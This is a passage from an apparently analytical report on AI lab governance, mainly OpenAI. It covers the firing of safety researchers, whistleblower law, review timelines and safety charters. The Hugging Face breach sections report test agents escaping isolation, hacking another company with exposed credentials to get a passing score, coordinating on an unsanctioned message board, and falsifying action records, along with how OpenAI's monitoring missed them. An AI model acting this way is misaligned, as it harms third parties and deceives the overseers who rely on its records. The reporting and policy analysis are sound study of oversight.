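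Within days, dozens of members of Congress called for action (Solender, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, 2026). The response was broader than after earlier warnings from AI company staff and included lawmakers who seldom join debates about AI (Reuters, *‘AI could kill all humans’*, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that month to pause advanced AI development, but it has not become law. Republican leaders showed little urgency, and one senior Democrat told Solender that Coxon was wrong.

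Coxon's effect is hard to separate from that of other events. OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems that summer, and Senate leaders were working on an AI bill before he resigned. He told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety but feared competition would force it to later. Congress could hold hearings about that fear, but a regulator would have had no specific misconduct to investigate.

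Some of Coxon's colleagues made the same point without leaving. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Another employee, Samuel Marks, wrote that AI could cause human extinction within a few years. Their statements suggest that Anthropic tolerates broad public criticism, but they disclosed no test results, and the company's own filing warned investors of existential risks. Publishing confidential evidence about a particular model would test that tolerance much more. The following month, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute over sensitive information.

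Coxon's resignation gave reporters and politicians a clear event to respond to, which another warning from a current employee might not have. It also freed him to speak to lawmakers without a manager's approval. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported that he and Kokotajlo were due to testify in October before the New York City Council, alongside representatives of the leading AI companies. The council was considering a proposal to give whistleblowers part of the fines that AI companies pay.

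Safety advocates who leave a developer lose access to its new models. Coxon's knowledge of Anthropic's systems will soon be out of date, while Hubinger can still examine the next model and object before its release. Departures also leave the remaining staff with fewer allies. In August 2024, Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that nearly half of OpenAI's researchers on the long-term dangers of AI had left.

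Federal scientists who resign may leave usable evidence behind, as the grazing specialists did with their deleted draft. When a researcher leaves a private AI developer, internal warnings stay in the company's files, and outsiders may need a subpoena to read them.

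## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in 2026

Around the end of September 2026, OpenAI dismissed safety researchers Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni and safety programme manager Jasmine Wang, accusing them of mishandling sensitive information. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), both researchers had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company's servers in July. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had invited to examine the incident.

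### From the first reports to the House letter

The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on October 1. OpenAI told CBS News that the three had acted "outside established company procedures" and that it had found a pattern of misconduct (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). It did not say what they had shared or with whom. According to Nolan's *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (2026), Bloomberg reported that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, wrote that the company appeared to be firing whistleblowers.

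On October 8 the three researchers published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety leadership. They urged the company to preserve its ability to monitor its models, keep its promise to bring in outside assessors, and let its safety researchers talk openly with researchers elsewhere. They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR. Instead, OpenAI named METR as one of its embedded assessors in November.

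OpenAI replied on October 9 that it had dismissed the three for a "breach of trust" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It said it agreed with the researchers' recommendations.

The Wall Street Journal gave a more specific explanation on October 22. According to Emarat Al Youm's *إقالة باحثين في "أوبن إيه آي" بعد اكتشاف محادثات سرية* (2026), it reported that OpenAI had acted after discovering that some of the three had turned on disappearing messages in chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) added that the company suspected them of leaking model designs to an outside expert.

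Casar and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Sam Altman on October 29. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) summarised what the lawmakers knew. OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones, and the chats were with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, a safety research group that had examined OpenAI's records alongside METR that summer. The lawmakers asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why sharing it was a fireable offence. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns, and asked it to promise not to fire staff who share safety information. They set a deadline of November 13.

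The letter could embarrass OpenAI but could not force it to answer. Democrats were the House minority, and The Next Web's *House Democrats want AI CEOs under oath* noted that only the Republican Speaker could arrange the hearings they had requested that summer. Congressman Greg Casar had already complained, according to his office, that OpenAI and Anthropic would not give him information he had requested.

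### The two accounts

OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear rules. In a statement for NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), it said that each had violated its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also gave NPR a memo in which a research leader told staff, the day before the researchers published their letter, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

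The researchers say that they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company. They also deny being the source for an article about the company's Astra model that The Information, a technology news site, published on September 1. Each described a different reason for the dismissal:

- Korbak said OpenAI told him, without details and with nothing in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
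- Balesni said a manager told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property. In the letter, the three wrote that he had worked with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, and had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.
- Wang said OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting, and its IT staff never acted on her request to remove it.

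These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Korbak could have been responsible for dealing with METR and still have told it more than his managers had approved. Wang explained why she could open the inbox, but that doesn't establish whether she read anything in it after she no longer needed access.

The Signal chats don't settle the matter either. Someone leaking a model's design might well use disappearing messages, but so might someone who just values privacy. Because the messages are gone, both sides may be unable to prove what the researchers did or didn't share.

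### At-will employment in California

OpenAI is based in San Francisco, and California's Labor Code treats a job with no fixed term as at-will. The employer needs no good reason to end the job and does not have to put a reason in writing. With three main exceptions, OpenAI could therefore lawfully dismiss someone over a vague loss of trust.

Some statutes forbid dismissal for particular reasons, such as race, sex or whistleblowing. Employees can also sue if a dismissal violates a fundamental public policy. The California Supreme Court recognised this claim in 1980 in *Tameny v. Atlantic Richfield*, in which a worker said an oil company had fired him for refusing to help fix petrol prices. The policy must come from a constitution, a statute or a regulation, so a general concern about dangerous AI would not support a claim.

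The third exception is a contract that limits dismissal, which courts can sometimes infer from a company's conduct. A company's promise not to retaliate might help an employee argue that such a contract exists. However, many employers have staff sign a statement that the job is at will, and courts usually follow it.

The whistleblower statute most relevant here, section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code, protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of law. It covers reports made as part of an employee's ordinary duties, so a safety researcher's routine memo can qualify. The First Amendment does not protect reports that government employees make as part of their duties.

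The statute protects only reports to a government agency, a supervisor, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. SB 53 extends protection to certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger, but only to officials or within the company. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, wrote on X that he knew of no law protecting disclosures to outside safety organisations. Nolan reported that Bullock thought there probably shouldn't be one.

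The week the dismissals became public, California's attorney general sent OpenAI an investigative subpoena about cybersecurity incidents. If the three researchers had taken evidence of a violation to his office, they would have had a much stronger claim to protection than if they had sent it to Redwood, though Redwood's researchers might have been better able to judge what it showed.

### What each side would have to show

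Suppose one of the three had also told a manager that OpenAI was breaking a safety commitment that the law required it to keep. A retaliation claim based on that warning would go through the following steps:

1. The researcher would have to show a protected report, meaning a reasonable belief that the company was breaking the law and a recipient whom the statute covers. The belief could be mistaken.
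2. The researcher would then have to show that the report was a contributing factor in the dismissal. It would not have to be the only reason or even the main one. Close timing would help, as would a manager's remark like the one Balesni described, or evidence that OpenAI had tolerated the same conduct by other staff.
3. OpenAI would have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the researcher anyway for legitimate and independent reasons.

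The California Supreme Court confirmed this test in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022). A related provision, in force since 2024, creates a rebuttable presumption of retaliation if an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected complaint.

The third step would require OpenAI to produce details it has kept from the public. It would have to identify the rules, show how each researcher broke them, and explain why it dismissed the researchers rather than warning them. In Wang's case, a dated request to the IT department could matter more than anything either side has said on X. But OpenAI would have to do this only if the researcher succeeded at the first two steps, and the first would be difficult if the only relevant contacts were with METR and Redwood. If the employment contract requires private arbitration, as many do, the public might still learn little.

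OpenAI would probably have to defend its check of the phones too. California generally bars employers from demanding access to employees' personal accounts and messages, except for material the employer reasonably believes is relevant to a misconduct investigation. It could also matter whether the researchers handed over their phones voluntarily.

### When a safety warning contains a secret

A single message can be both a safety disclosure and a breach of confidence. The Information's September article was about a secret technique behind Astra and worries over whether OpenAI could still monitor the model. A researcher who wanted an outside expert's opinion on that risk would have to explain at least roughly how the technique worked. The explanation would describe a risk to the public but might also help a competitor copy the model.

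California's whistleblower statute expressly does not apply when an employer acts against someone for breaching the confidentiality of trade secrets. An employer can therefore argue that it punished the researcher for disclosing a secret, not for giving the warning. The researcher would then have to separate the two, perhaps by showing that the information was not really secret or that the company had already let the recipient see it.

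Working with outside assessors makes it harder to tell which confidential information an employee may share. OpenAI had given METR and Redwood six days of access, so they already had some of its confidential information with its permission. Someone in Korbak's position would have had to decide many times a day which questions he could answer. A written scope for those conversations would have protected both him and the company. If there was one, neither side has published it.

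OpenAI had been through a similar dispute before. In April 2024 it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner later said the supposed leak was a document about safety measures that he had sent to outside researchers for comment. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* recounts that he had earlier received a formal warning for giving the board a memo about weak security, and that the company questioned him about his team's loyalty before dismissing him. This account is mostly his own, but both his case and Balesni's raise the question of whether a researcher had removed enough detail before sharing a safety document.

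OpenAI has good reason to worry about leaks. In October 2026 authorities arrested another of its engineers, who is accused of hiding a recording device in an executive meeting room and has pleaded not guilty. A company would struggle to keep secrets if every employee could decide which outsiders to share them with.

### Ryan Beiermeister's dismissal

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, the vice president who led its product policy team. The Wall Street Journal reported the following month that the company had accused her of sex discrimination against a male colleague. She called the allegation "absolutely false".

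Before her dismissal, Beiermeister told colleagues that she opposed a planned "adult mode", which would allow erotic conversations in ChatGPT. She worried that it could harm users, and doubted that OpenAI could keep the material away from teenagers or block content involving child exploitation. OpenAI said her departure had nothing to do with any issue she had raised.

Her alleged offence was separate from her safety work, so it should be easier to judge. An investigator could interview the colleague and check how she had treated others, without deciding whether adult mode was dangerous. Korbak and Balesni's alleged misconduct was part of the same activity as their safety work. Outsiders can't check the evidence in either case, though, and even a true accusation could have been a pretext for removing a critic.

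### If the three had been federal employees

Tenured federal employees get advance notice and a chance to answer before they are dismissed. Korbak said that on the day he learned of his dismissal, a security guard took his badge and walked him out of the building. An agency could also have removed him from the office immediately, but it would usually have had to keep paying him during the notice period.

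Korbak could also have reviewed the material behind the charge, which might have made the greatest difference. He could have disputed particular messages to METR, and Wang could have produced her request to the IT department before a final decision.

If they had appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, the agency would have had to prove the charged misconduct by a preponderance of the evidence and defend dismissal as a reasonable penalty. It could not have won by proving a different offence it raised later. The appeal would also have produced a record of the evidence and, in most cases, a public decision.

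Federal whistleblower law might have helped the researchers even more, because it can protect disclosures to outsiders. Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal, told a reporter in 2003 that the government was cancelling marshals' missions on overnight flights despite a warning about hijackings. The Transportation Security Administration fired him for revealing sensitive security information. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that only a statute or a presidential secrecy order could remove his protection, and that the agency's regulations could not. OpenAI's confidentiality policies, by contrast, can be enough to justify a dismissal. A federal scientist might still not be protected for revealing a company's trade secrets, because a criminal statute forbids federal staff to disclose them.

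Federal employment would have hurt the researchers in one respect. Government staff who use a personal messaging account for official business must copy or forward the messages to an official account within 20 days, and an agency may discipline them for deliberately failing to do so. Sending disappearing Signal messages about official work could therefore have been an offence in itself. However, the Fourth Amendment would have restricted an agency's search of their personal phones, whereas it does not restrict searches by a private company.

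None of this would have guaranteed that the researchers kept their jobs, as the EPA's 2025 dismissals show. The main effect of the procedure would have been to let the researchers, and probably the public, know what OpenAI thought the researchers had done.

### Evidence of a chilling effect

The three wrote in their letter that communications about the dismissals were making OpenAI's remaining staff "afraid to speak". Wang argued that employees would learn not to raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups. She also said people inside the company were hearing vague rumours meant to discredit the three.

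This evidence is thin because it comes from people in a dispute with OpenAI, who were describing a workplace they had just left. Forlini reported continuing controversy among staff, which suggests that at least some were still talking. No survey has compared employees' willingness to object before and after the dismissals. OpenAI's denial is not much stronger, because a research leader may be among the last to hear that staff are afraid.

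In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune about a "chilling effect" on OpenAI staff who tried to publish research on the risks of advanced AI. He blamed the growing influence of the company's communications and lobbying teams. If he was right, some of the caution that people now attribute to the dismissals predates them.

Useful evidence would include how many concerns staff raised through internal channels each month and how often they contacted approved outside assessors. Even these figures would be hard to interpret, since a fall could mean that employees were frightened or that there was less to report.

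### Job offers as protection

AI researchers have a form of job security that most federal scientists lack, because their skills are scarce and another employer may want to hire them immediately. In January 2026, the start-up Thinking Machines Lab told its staff that it had fired Zoph, a cofounder. OpenAI announced that week that it had hired him and two colleagues who would report to him, according to Fortune (2026).

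Safety researchers have moved in the same way. After Jan Leike accused OpenAI in 2024 of putting "shiny products" ahead of safety, he joined Anthropic, as did the OpenAI cofounder John Schulman. Another cofounder, Ilya Sutskever, started his own company. Fortune (2024) described all three departures. California makes such moves easier by refusing to enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor.

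For an individual, being able to change jobs easily can be better than tenure. A toxicologist at a public agency who is moved to unwanted work can keep her salary and appeal, perhaps for years, while an AI researcher can take a better-paid job elsewhere within weeks. Managers may also listen more if they think a researcher, or especially a whole team, might leave. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned. The threat worked and Altman returned within days, but board members concerned about safety lost their seats.

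The protection is uneven. Zoph's experience may be a poor guide to the prospects of a programme manager, or of a researcher whose last employer has publicly accused her of a breach of trust. Rival developers have their own secrets to protect and may hesitate to hire her. Foreign staff on common work visas generally have up to 60 days after their job ends to find a new sponsor, change their status or leave the country.

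A new job helps even less with the work a researcher leaves behind, because the researcher loses access to the old employer's models. The EPA's toxicologists had tenure, so they at least stayed at the agency, where an inspector general could interview them and read their emails.

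## Warnings before the Hugging Face breach, and the time allowed for safety review

Even when safety staff keep their jobs and their access to a developer's models, they need managers who will allow time to address what they find. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Months earlier, two employees had reportedly warned executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time.

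### What is known about the two warnings

The New York Times broke the story on September 29, 2026, and other outlets syndicated it, including The Straits Times as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The reporters had seen emails from the two employees, who worried that OpenAI's monitoring was too weak to gauge how advanced the models were or to keep them secure. The claim that OpenAI took no extra security measures comes from the workers themselves, who spoke anonymously. Twenty House Democrats repeated the account in their October letter to Sam Altman, but Constantin reports that they were citing the Times, so the letter is not independent evidence.

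OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri responded that the company takes every safety report and concern seriously and has internal channels for raising them, according to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026). This does not settle whether executives rejected the two warnings. Representative Greg Casar had earlier sent the company questions about its cybersecurity incidents, on August 10, and the lawmakers say its August 31 reply did not mention the warnings. Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient, partly because OpenAI had not released the logs he asked for.

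OpenAI's own publications support the substance of the employees' concern. OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not monitored every run in which a model could use tools, such as a web browser or a program for running code. Constantin reports that in October OpenAI tried its new monitors on a replay of the breach, and that they raised an alarm more than 30 hours ahead.

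A replay is an easier test than a live incident because the designers already know what went wrong. It is also unclear whether the two employees asked for this kind of monitoring. They seem to have identified a real weakness, but the evidence does not show that acting on their emails would have prevented the breach.

The emails may still matter in court, because a written warning can help a plaintiff show that a company should have foreseen the harm. Marcus (2026) predicted in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* that anyone who sues OpenAI over harm from its agents will rely heavily on the Times story. But the public learned of the emails ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed the breach, and only because someone let reporters see them.

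### Signals that staff saw between May and July

The breach began with routine cybersecurity tests. OpenAI gave AI agents hacking tasks in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet, and it switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. The agents got out of that environment, found login credentials that people had left exposed online, and used them to enter parts of Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13, looking for ways to get a passing score.

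OpenAI's staff had noticed signs of trouble well before then. In a technical report on the incident, OpenAI gave this sequence:

- **Around May 26:** An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- **June 27:** A security tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced the activity to a cybersecurity test and advised that the test could continue.
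- **July 5:** After another alert, staff found that agents had taken control of a software service in the test environment. They took it offline and closed the routes they knew about.
- **July 7:** The tests resumed. The next day, agents began reaching the internet again.
- **July 19 and 20:** A further alert led staff to connect the agents with a break-in that Hugging Face had announced on July 16. They stopped the tests.

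Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. This failure differed from the one in the emails, in which executives reportedly heard the two employees but put the schedule first. On June 27, the responders themselves thought it was safe to continue, so giving them more authority would not have changed their advice.

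The information was also scattered across teams. One team had seen the message board in May, but in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand that the agents were communicating. If there had been more than two days between the shutdown and the restart, someone might have connected what the two groups knew.

### What METR's investigation covered

OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit evaluator, to examine how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Agents explained in their written reasoning why they were joining, even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task.

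This finding supports the employees' concern, since a monitor that read the agents' reasoning would have had plenty to report. But monitoring may also have limits, because agents falsified small parts of the record of their actions in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts that METR evaluated.

METR's investigation was too limited to establish whether managers ignored their staff. It mostly covered July 7 to 13, and its agreed scope excluded the earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's own investigation. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR wrote that the company removed nothing important to the report's conclusions beyond what the report noted. By contrast, the inspector general who investigated the EPA toxicologists' complaints could read managers' emails and ask managers why they had overruled a scientist.

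METR published its findings on August 26, five weeks after OpenAI disclosed the breach, whereas the toxicologists waited more than three years.

### Environmental reviews and model releases compared

Federal environmental reviews take far longer than the intervals between AI model releases. The Council on Environmental Quality found that impact statements completed from 2010 to 2018 took a median of 3.5 years, from the public notice that began the review to the agency's decision. A quarter took more than six years. Reviews have since become shorter. The council reported a median of about 2.2 years for statements completed in 2024, although it measured only to the final statement, which comes somewhat before the decision.

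The 2023 amendments to NEPA set a limit of two years for a full impact statement and one year for the shorter environmental assessment. An agency can extend either deadline after consulting the project's sponsor.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google release major models every few months. The table covers their main general-purpose models over part of 2025 and early 2026, before the breach disrupted OpenAI's schedule. It leaves out smaller and specialised versions. The last column shows 2.2 years (about 803 days) divided by the average gap between releases.

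| Developer | Models and release dates | Average gap | Releases per median review |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5 (August 7, 2025), GPT-5.1 (November 12), GPT-5.2 (December 11), GPT-5.4 (March 5, 2026) | 70 days | 11 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 (May 22, 2025), Opus 4.1 (August 5), Opus 4.5 (November 24), Opus 4.6 (February 5, 2026) | 86 days | 9 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 25, 2025), Gemini 3 Pro (November 18), Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 19, 2026) | 166 days | 5 |

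At this pace, the three companies would release about 25 major models in the time an agency takes to complete a typical impact statement. The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because many of these releases were modest updates. An update may be more like a routine project that needs only an environmental assessment, but OpenAI would still release five models within the one-year limit for such an assessment.

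Developers spend much of the interval training the model, so safety staff get only part of it for testing. Developers do not routinely publish how long their staff have with a finished version, so the evidence comes mainly from press reports about OpenAI. In 2024 the company compressed its tests for catastrophic risks from GPT-4o into one week, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*, which drew on the Washington Post. Employees said the company had sent out launch party invitations before the testing began, and one of them said, "We basically failed at the process."

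In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week with o3, a model that reasons at length before answering. By comparison, the EPA's chemical assessors had 90 days for a review. OpenAI's testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, and one of them said some dangerous capabilities came to light only after two months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its work more efficient. This is plausible, since software can run thousands of test questions overnight, but people still have to work out what an unexpected result means.

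### What agency analysts could do with the time

Some facts about a river take a year to collect. Salmon may return to spawn in only one season, and a biologist has to wait another year to learn whether a dry one was typical. A long review lets analysts gather this evidence before construction begins. AI evaluators can repeat many experiments in hours, but they also need time to study harms that develop slowly, such as a user's growing emotional dependence on a chatbot.

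Staff also need time to check the tests themselves. After the breach, OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks in the hacking test had never been solved by any model, and some may have been impossible. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. If staff had found and removed them beforehand, fewer agents might have looked for a way to cheat.

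Outside comment takes at least several weeks. Until the Council on Environmental Quality rescinded its national rules in 2025, agencies had to allow at least 45 days for comments on a draft impact statement, which gave a state wildlife department time to read the draft and a fishing club time to hire an expert. About 46 days passed between the internal team's observations in May and the start of the attack on Hugging Face. That would have been long enough for one round of comments if anyone outside had known what the team had seen.

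Time also helps analysts find allies, such as the Fish and Wildlife Service in the grazing case. AI researchers can find allies quickly once a danger is public. One week after OpenAI disclosed the breach, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter calling on the US government to act, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). The signers included OpenAI's chief scientist and a cofounder of Anthropic. Before a release, though, an evaluator may know of a problem for only a few days and may be forbidden to describe it to anyone outside the company.

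Taylor described how agency analysts could use the threat of delay in court to bargain. An AI evaluator who asks managers for two more weeks usually has no outsider who will impose a longer delay if they refuse.

### Whether slowness was the leverage

Even if delay gave analysts influence, there is some evidence against the conclusion that slower reviews gave them more. Critics of NEPA collected it to argue against slow reviews on other grounds.

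Long reviews have held up projects that many environmental analysts would support. SunZia, a power line built to carry wind energy from New Mexico to Arizona, entered the permitting process in 2006, and construction began in 2023. Bennon and Wilson (2023) examined lawsuits over large energy and transport projects and found that nearly two-thirds of solar projects ended up in court, the highest rate of any project type they studied. Edwards and Sutherland, writing for the Property and Environment Research Center, a think tank that favours market-based conservation, studied Forest Service projects to reduce wildfire risk. They found that controlled burns needing a full impact statement began an average of 7.2 years after the review started, and a wildfire could burn the forest in that time.

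Much of the delay also had little to do with what analysts wanted. Ruple, Pleune and Heiny (2022) studied more than 41,000 Forest Service decisions and traced many of the delays to shortages of staff and money, waits for information from project sponsors, and poor coordination with other agencies. If a project is delayed because the agency needs to hire a hydrologist, the delay gives the biologist on the team no extra bargaining power.

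The threat of delay gives the biologist influence only if managers can avoid the delay by listening. If every review takes four years whatever the managers do, they have no reason to make concessions. The biologist has far more influence if a review takes six months when the agency deals with the main objections, and three years when it ignores them and loses in court. The grazing specialists had plenty of time, but managers still rewrote their draft, probably because they did not expect to face consequences.

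The threat of additional delay therefore seems to have mattered more than slowness itself. Analysts still need a minimum amount of time, and agencies can allow them less. In April 2025 the Interior Department announced emergency procedures that cut environmental assessments for energy and mining projects to 14 days and full impact statements to about 28. The following month it approved a uranium mine in Utah under the 14-day procedure. A biologist on that schedule has hardly more time than an AI evaluator and cannot observe a breeding season.

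### What frequent releases offer safety staff

Frequent model releases have some advantages for the people who test them. An AI evaluator who loses an argument about one model may get another chance in three months, with better evidence. By then millions of people may have used the earlier model, and the company will know which predicted harms occurred. A biologist who loses an argument about a dam gets no second chance, because the Army Corps of Engineers decides only once whether to build it. Evaluators can also reuse their tests, which makes a sudden change between two models easy to notice.

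A developer can withdraw or restrict a model much more easily than the Corps can remove a dam. This reduces the damage from a wrong decision for many kinds of harm and weakens the case for a single, very long review before each release. Withdrawing or restricting a model helps less if it has given someone instructions for making a weapon, because nobody can take the instructions back. It doesn't help with open-weight models, which users can download and keep.

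The Hugging Face breach shows another limit of reviews tied to release dates. It happened during testing, and the model that mainly drove it was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so such a review would have missed it. To prevent this kind of harm, staff need a chance to object before a training run or a dangerous test begins, and the power to interrupt it.

Repeated decisions can also wear staff down. If managers override the same objection for four models in a year without a disaster, they may start to treat it as a formality. The evaluators may begin to doubt it too, even though the fifth model could be much more capable.

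### Pauses in 2026

Developers can change their schedules when they consider the reasons strong enough. On July 25, five days after it linked its agents to the breach, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model mainly responsible. In August it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI wrote that the new security work had caused "great cost and delays" to its research.

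Fortune (2026) described this as the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety. Another reason for caution was the company's early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, the policy under which it had promised to pause development at that level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also slowed Astra's release. By the end of September, OpenAI had announced that it would not release a version called GPT-6.1 Astra, according to 凤凰网科技's *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026).

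Anthropic had made a smaller adjustment before the breach. In June it released a safer version of Mythos, its most capable model for hacking, and one of its managers told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative".

These decisions weaken the claim that competition makes delay impossible, but they give less reason to think that staff can influence such decisions. OpenAI reportedly refused to slow its tests when two employees raised concerns privately, then stopped training after its agents had attacked another company and the attack had become public. The evidence about Astra is more encouraging because it came from an assessment before release and was used in applying a policy that already set a threshold for pausing.

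OpenAI's new procedure for alerts may help staff more than a single pause. When its monitors detect a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the company pages its safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. On June 27, the test continued because the responders saw no need to stop it. Under the new procedure, staff no longer have to prove the danger, because an unresolved alarm of this severity is reason enough to stop. The monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors, and managers under pressure to ship may be tempted to reduce it.

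By November 18, OpenAI had extended its monitoring to all internal uses of its models that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). The House Democrats had asked the company to keep its most capable models paused until there was independent oversight, but could not require it to. Later that month, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic were still complaining that managers put winning the race ahead of safety, according to an Axios report summarised in The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful*.

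## Company charters, safety policies and resident evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

NEPA led federal agencies to hire environmental analysts, but no statute required OpenAI or Anthropic to set up a safety team. Safety staff at the two companies have drawn most of their authority from documents the companies wrote. How much these documents help an employee who objects to a release depends on who can change them and who can sue the company for ignoring them.

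### OpenAI's charter and the board's attempt to remove Sam Altman

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. In 2018 it published a charter, a short statement of principles, stating that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". OpenAI also promised that if another careful project came close to building human-level AI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it. A legislature would probably not require this of a company. But the charter is a public statement, separate from the certificate of incorporation that a company files with the state. An employee who thought a rival had come close enough could quote the promise to managers but could not sue over it.

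When OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money, the nonprofit's board kept legal control of it, and the directors' duty was to the nonprofit's mission rather than to investors. On November 17, 2023, the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Staff had supplied some of the evidence. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director himself, later testified that he had sent other directors a 52-page memo about Altman's conduct. Helen Toner, another director, said afterwards that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

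Altman was back within five days, although the board had the authority to dismiss him. No court had overturned the decision, and a law firm's review later concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion. They gave way because they could not run the company without its staff and investors. Nearly all the staff had threatened to leave, and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered them jobs. Many employees also stood to gain from a planned share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion.

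### The 2025 promises to two attorneys general

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance a stated public benefit against shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept a stake of about 26 percent and the power to appoint and remove the corporation's directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities and could have sued to block the change, let it proceed after OpenAI accepted conditions.

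The directors of OpenAI's business must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, on questions of safety and security. The Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, can require safeguards or halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee's chair may attend the business's board meetings but may not be a member of that board.

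These conditions give safety staff more support than the 2018 charter did. A committee above the chief executive has a specific power to stop a release, and OpenAI cannot withdraw a promise to an attorney general by editing a web page. Employees still can't enforce the conditions on their own. They can take evidence to an attorney general, who may decide not to act. An employee could also bring a charity case in California's name, but only with the state attorney general's permission.

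### The disputed reorganisation of the Preparedness team

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether its models posed catastrophic risks and designed safeguards against them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after the Hugging Face breach, and given its work to senior staff on existing teams. An OpenAI spokesperson said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), but the Financial Times did not withdraw its report. OpenAI said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

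The two accounts agree on most of the facts. OpenAI still had people responsible for each type of risk, and nobody appears to have lost a job. The accounts differ mainly on whether specialists who work in different groups under the same head of safety are still a team. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run Preparedness for about five months, moved to a narrower role studying AI that improves itself.

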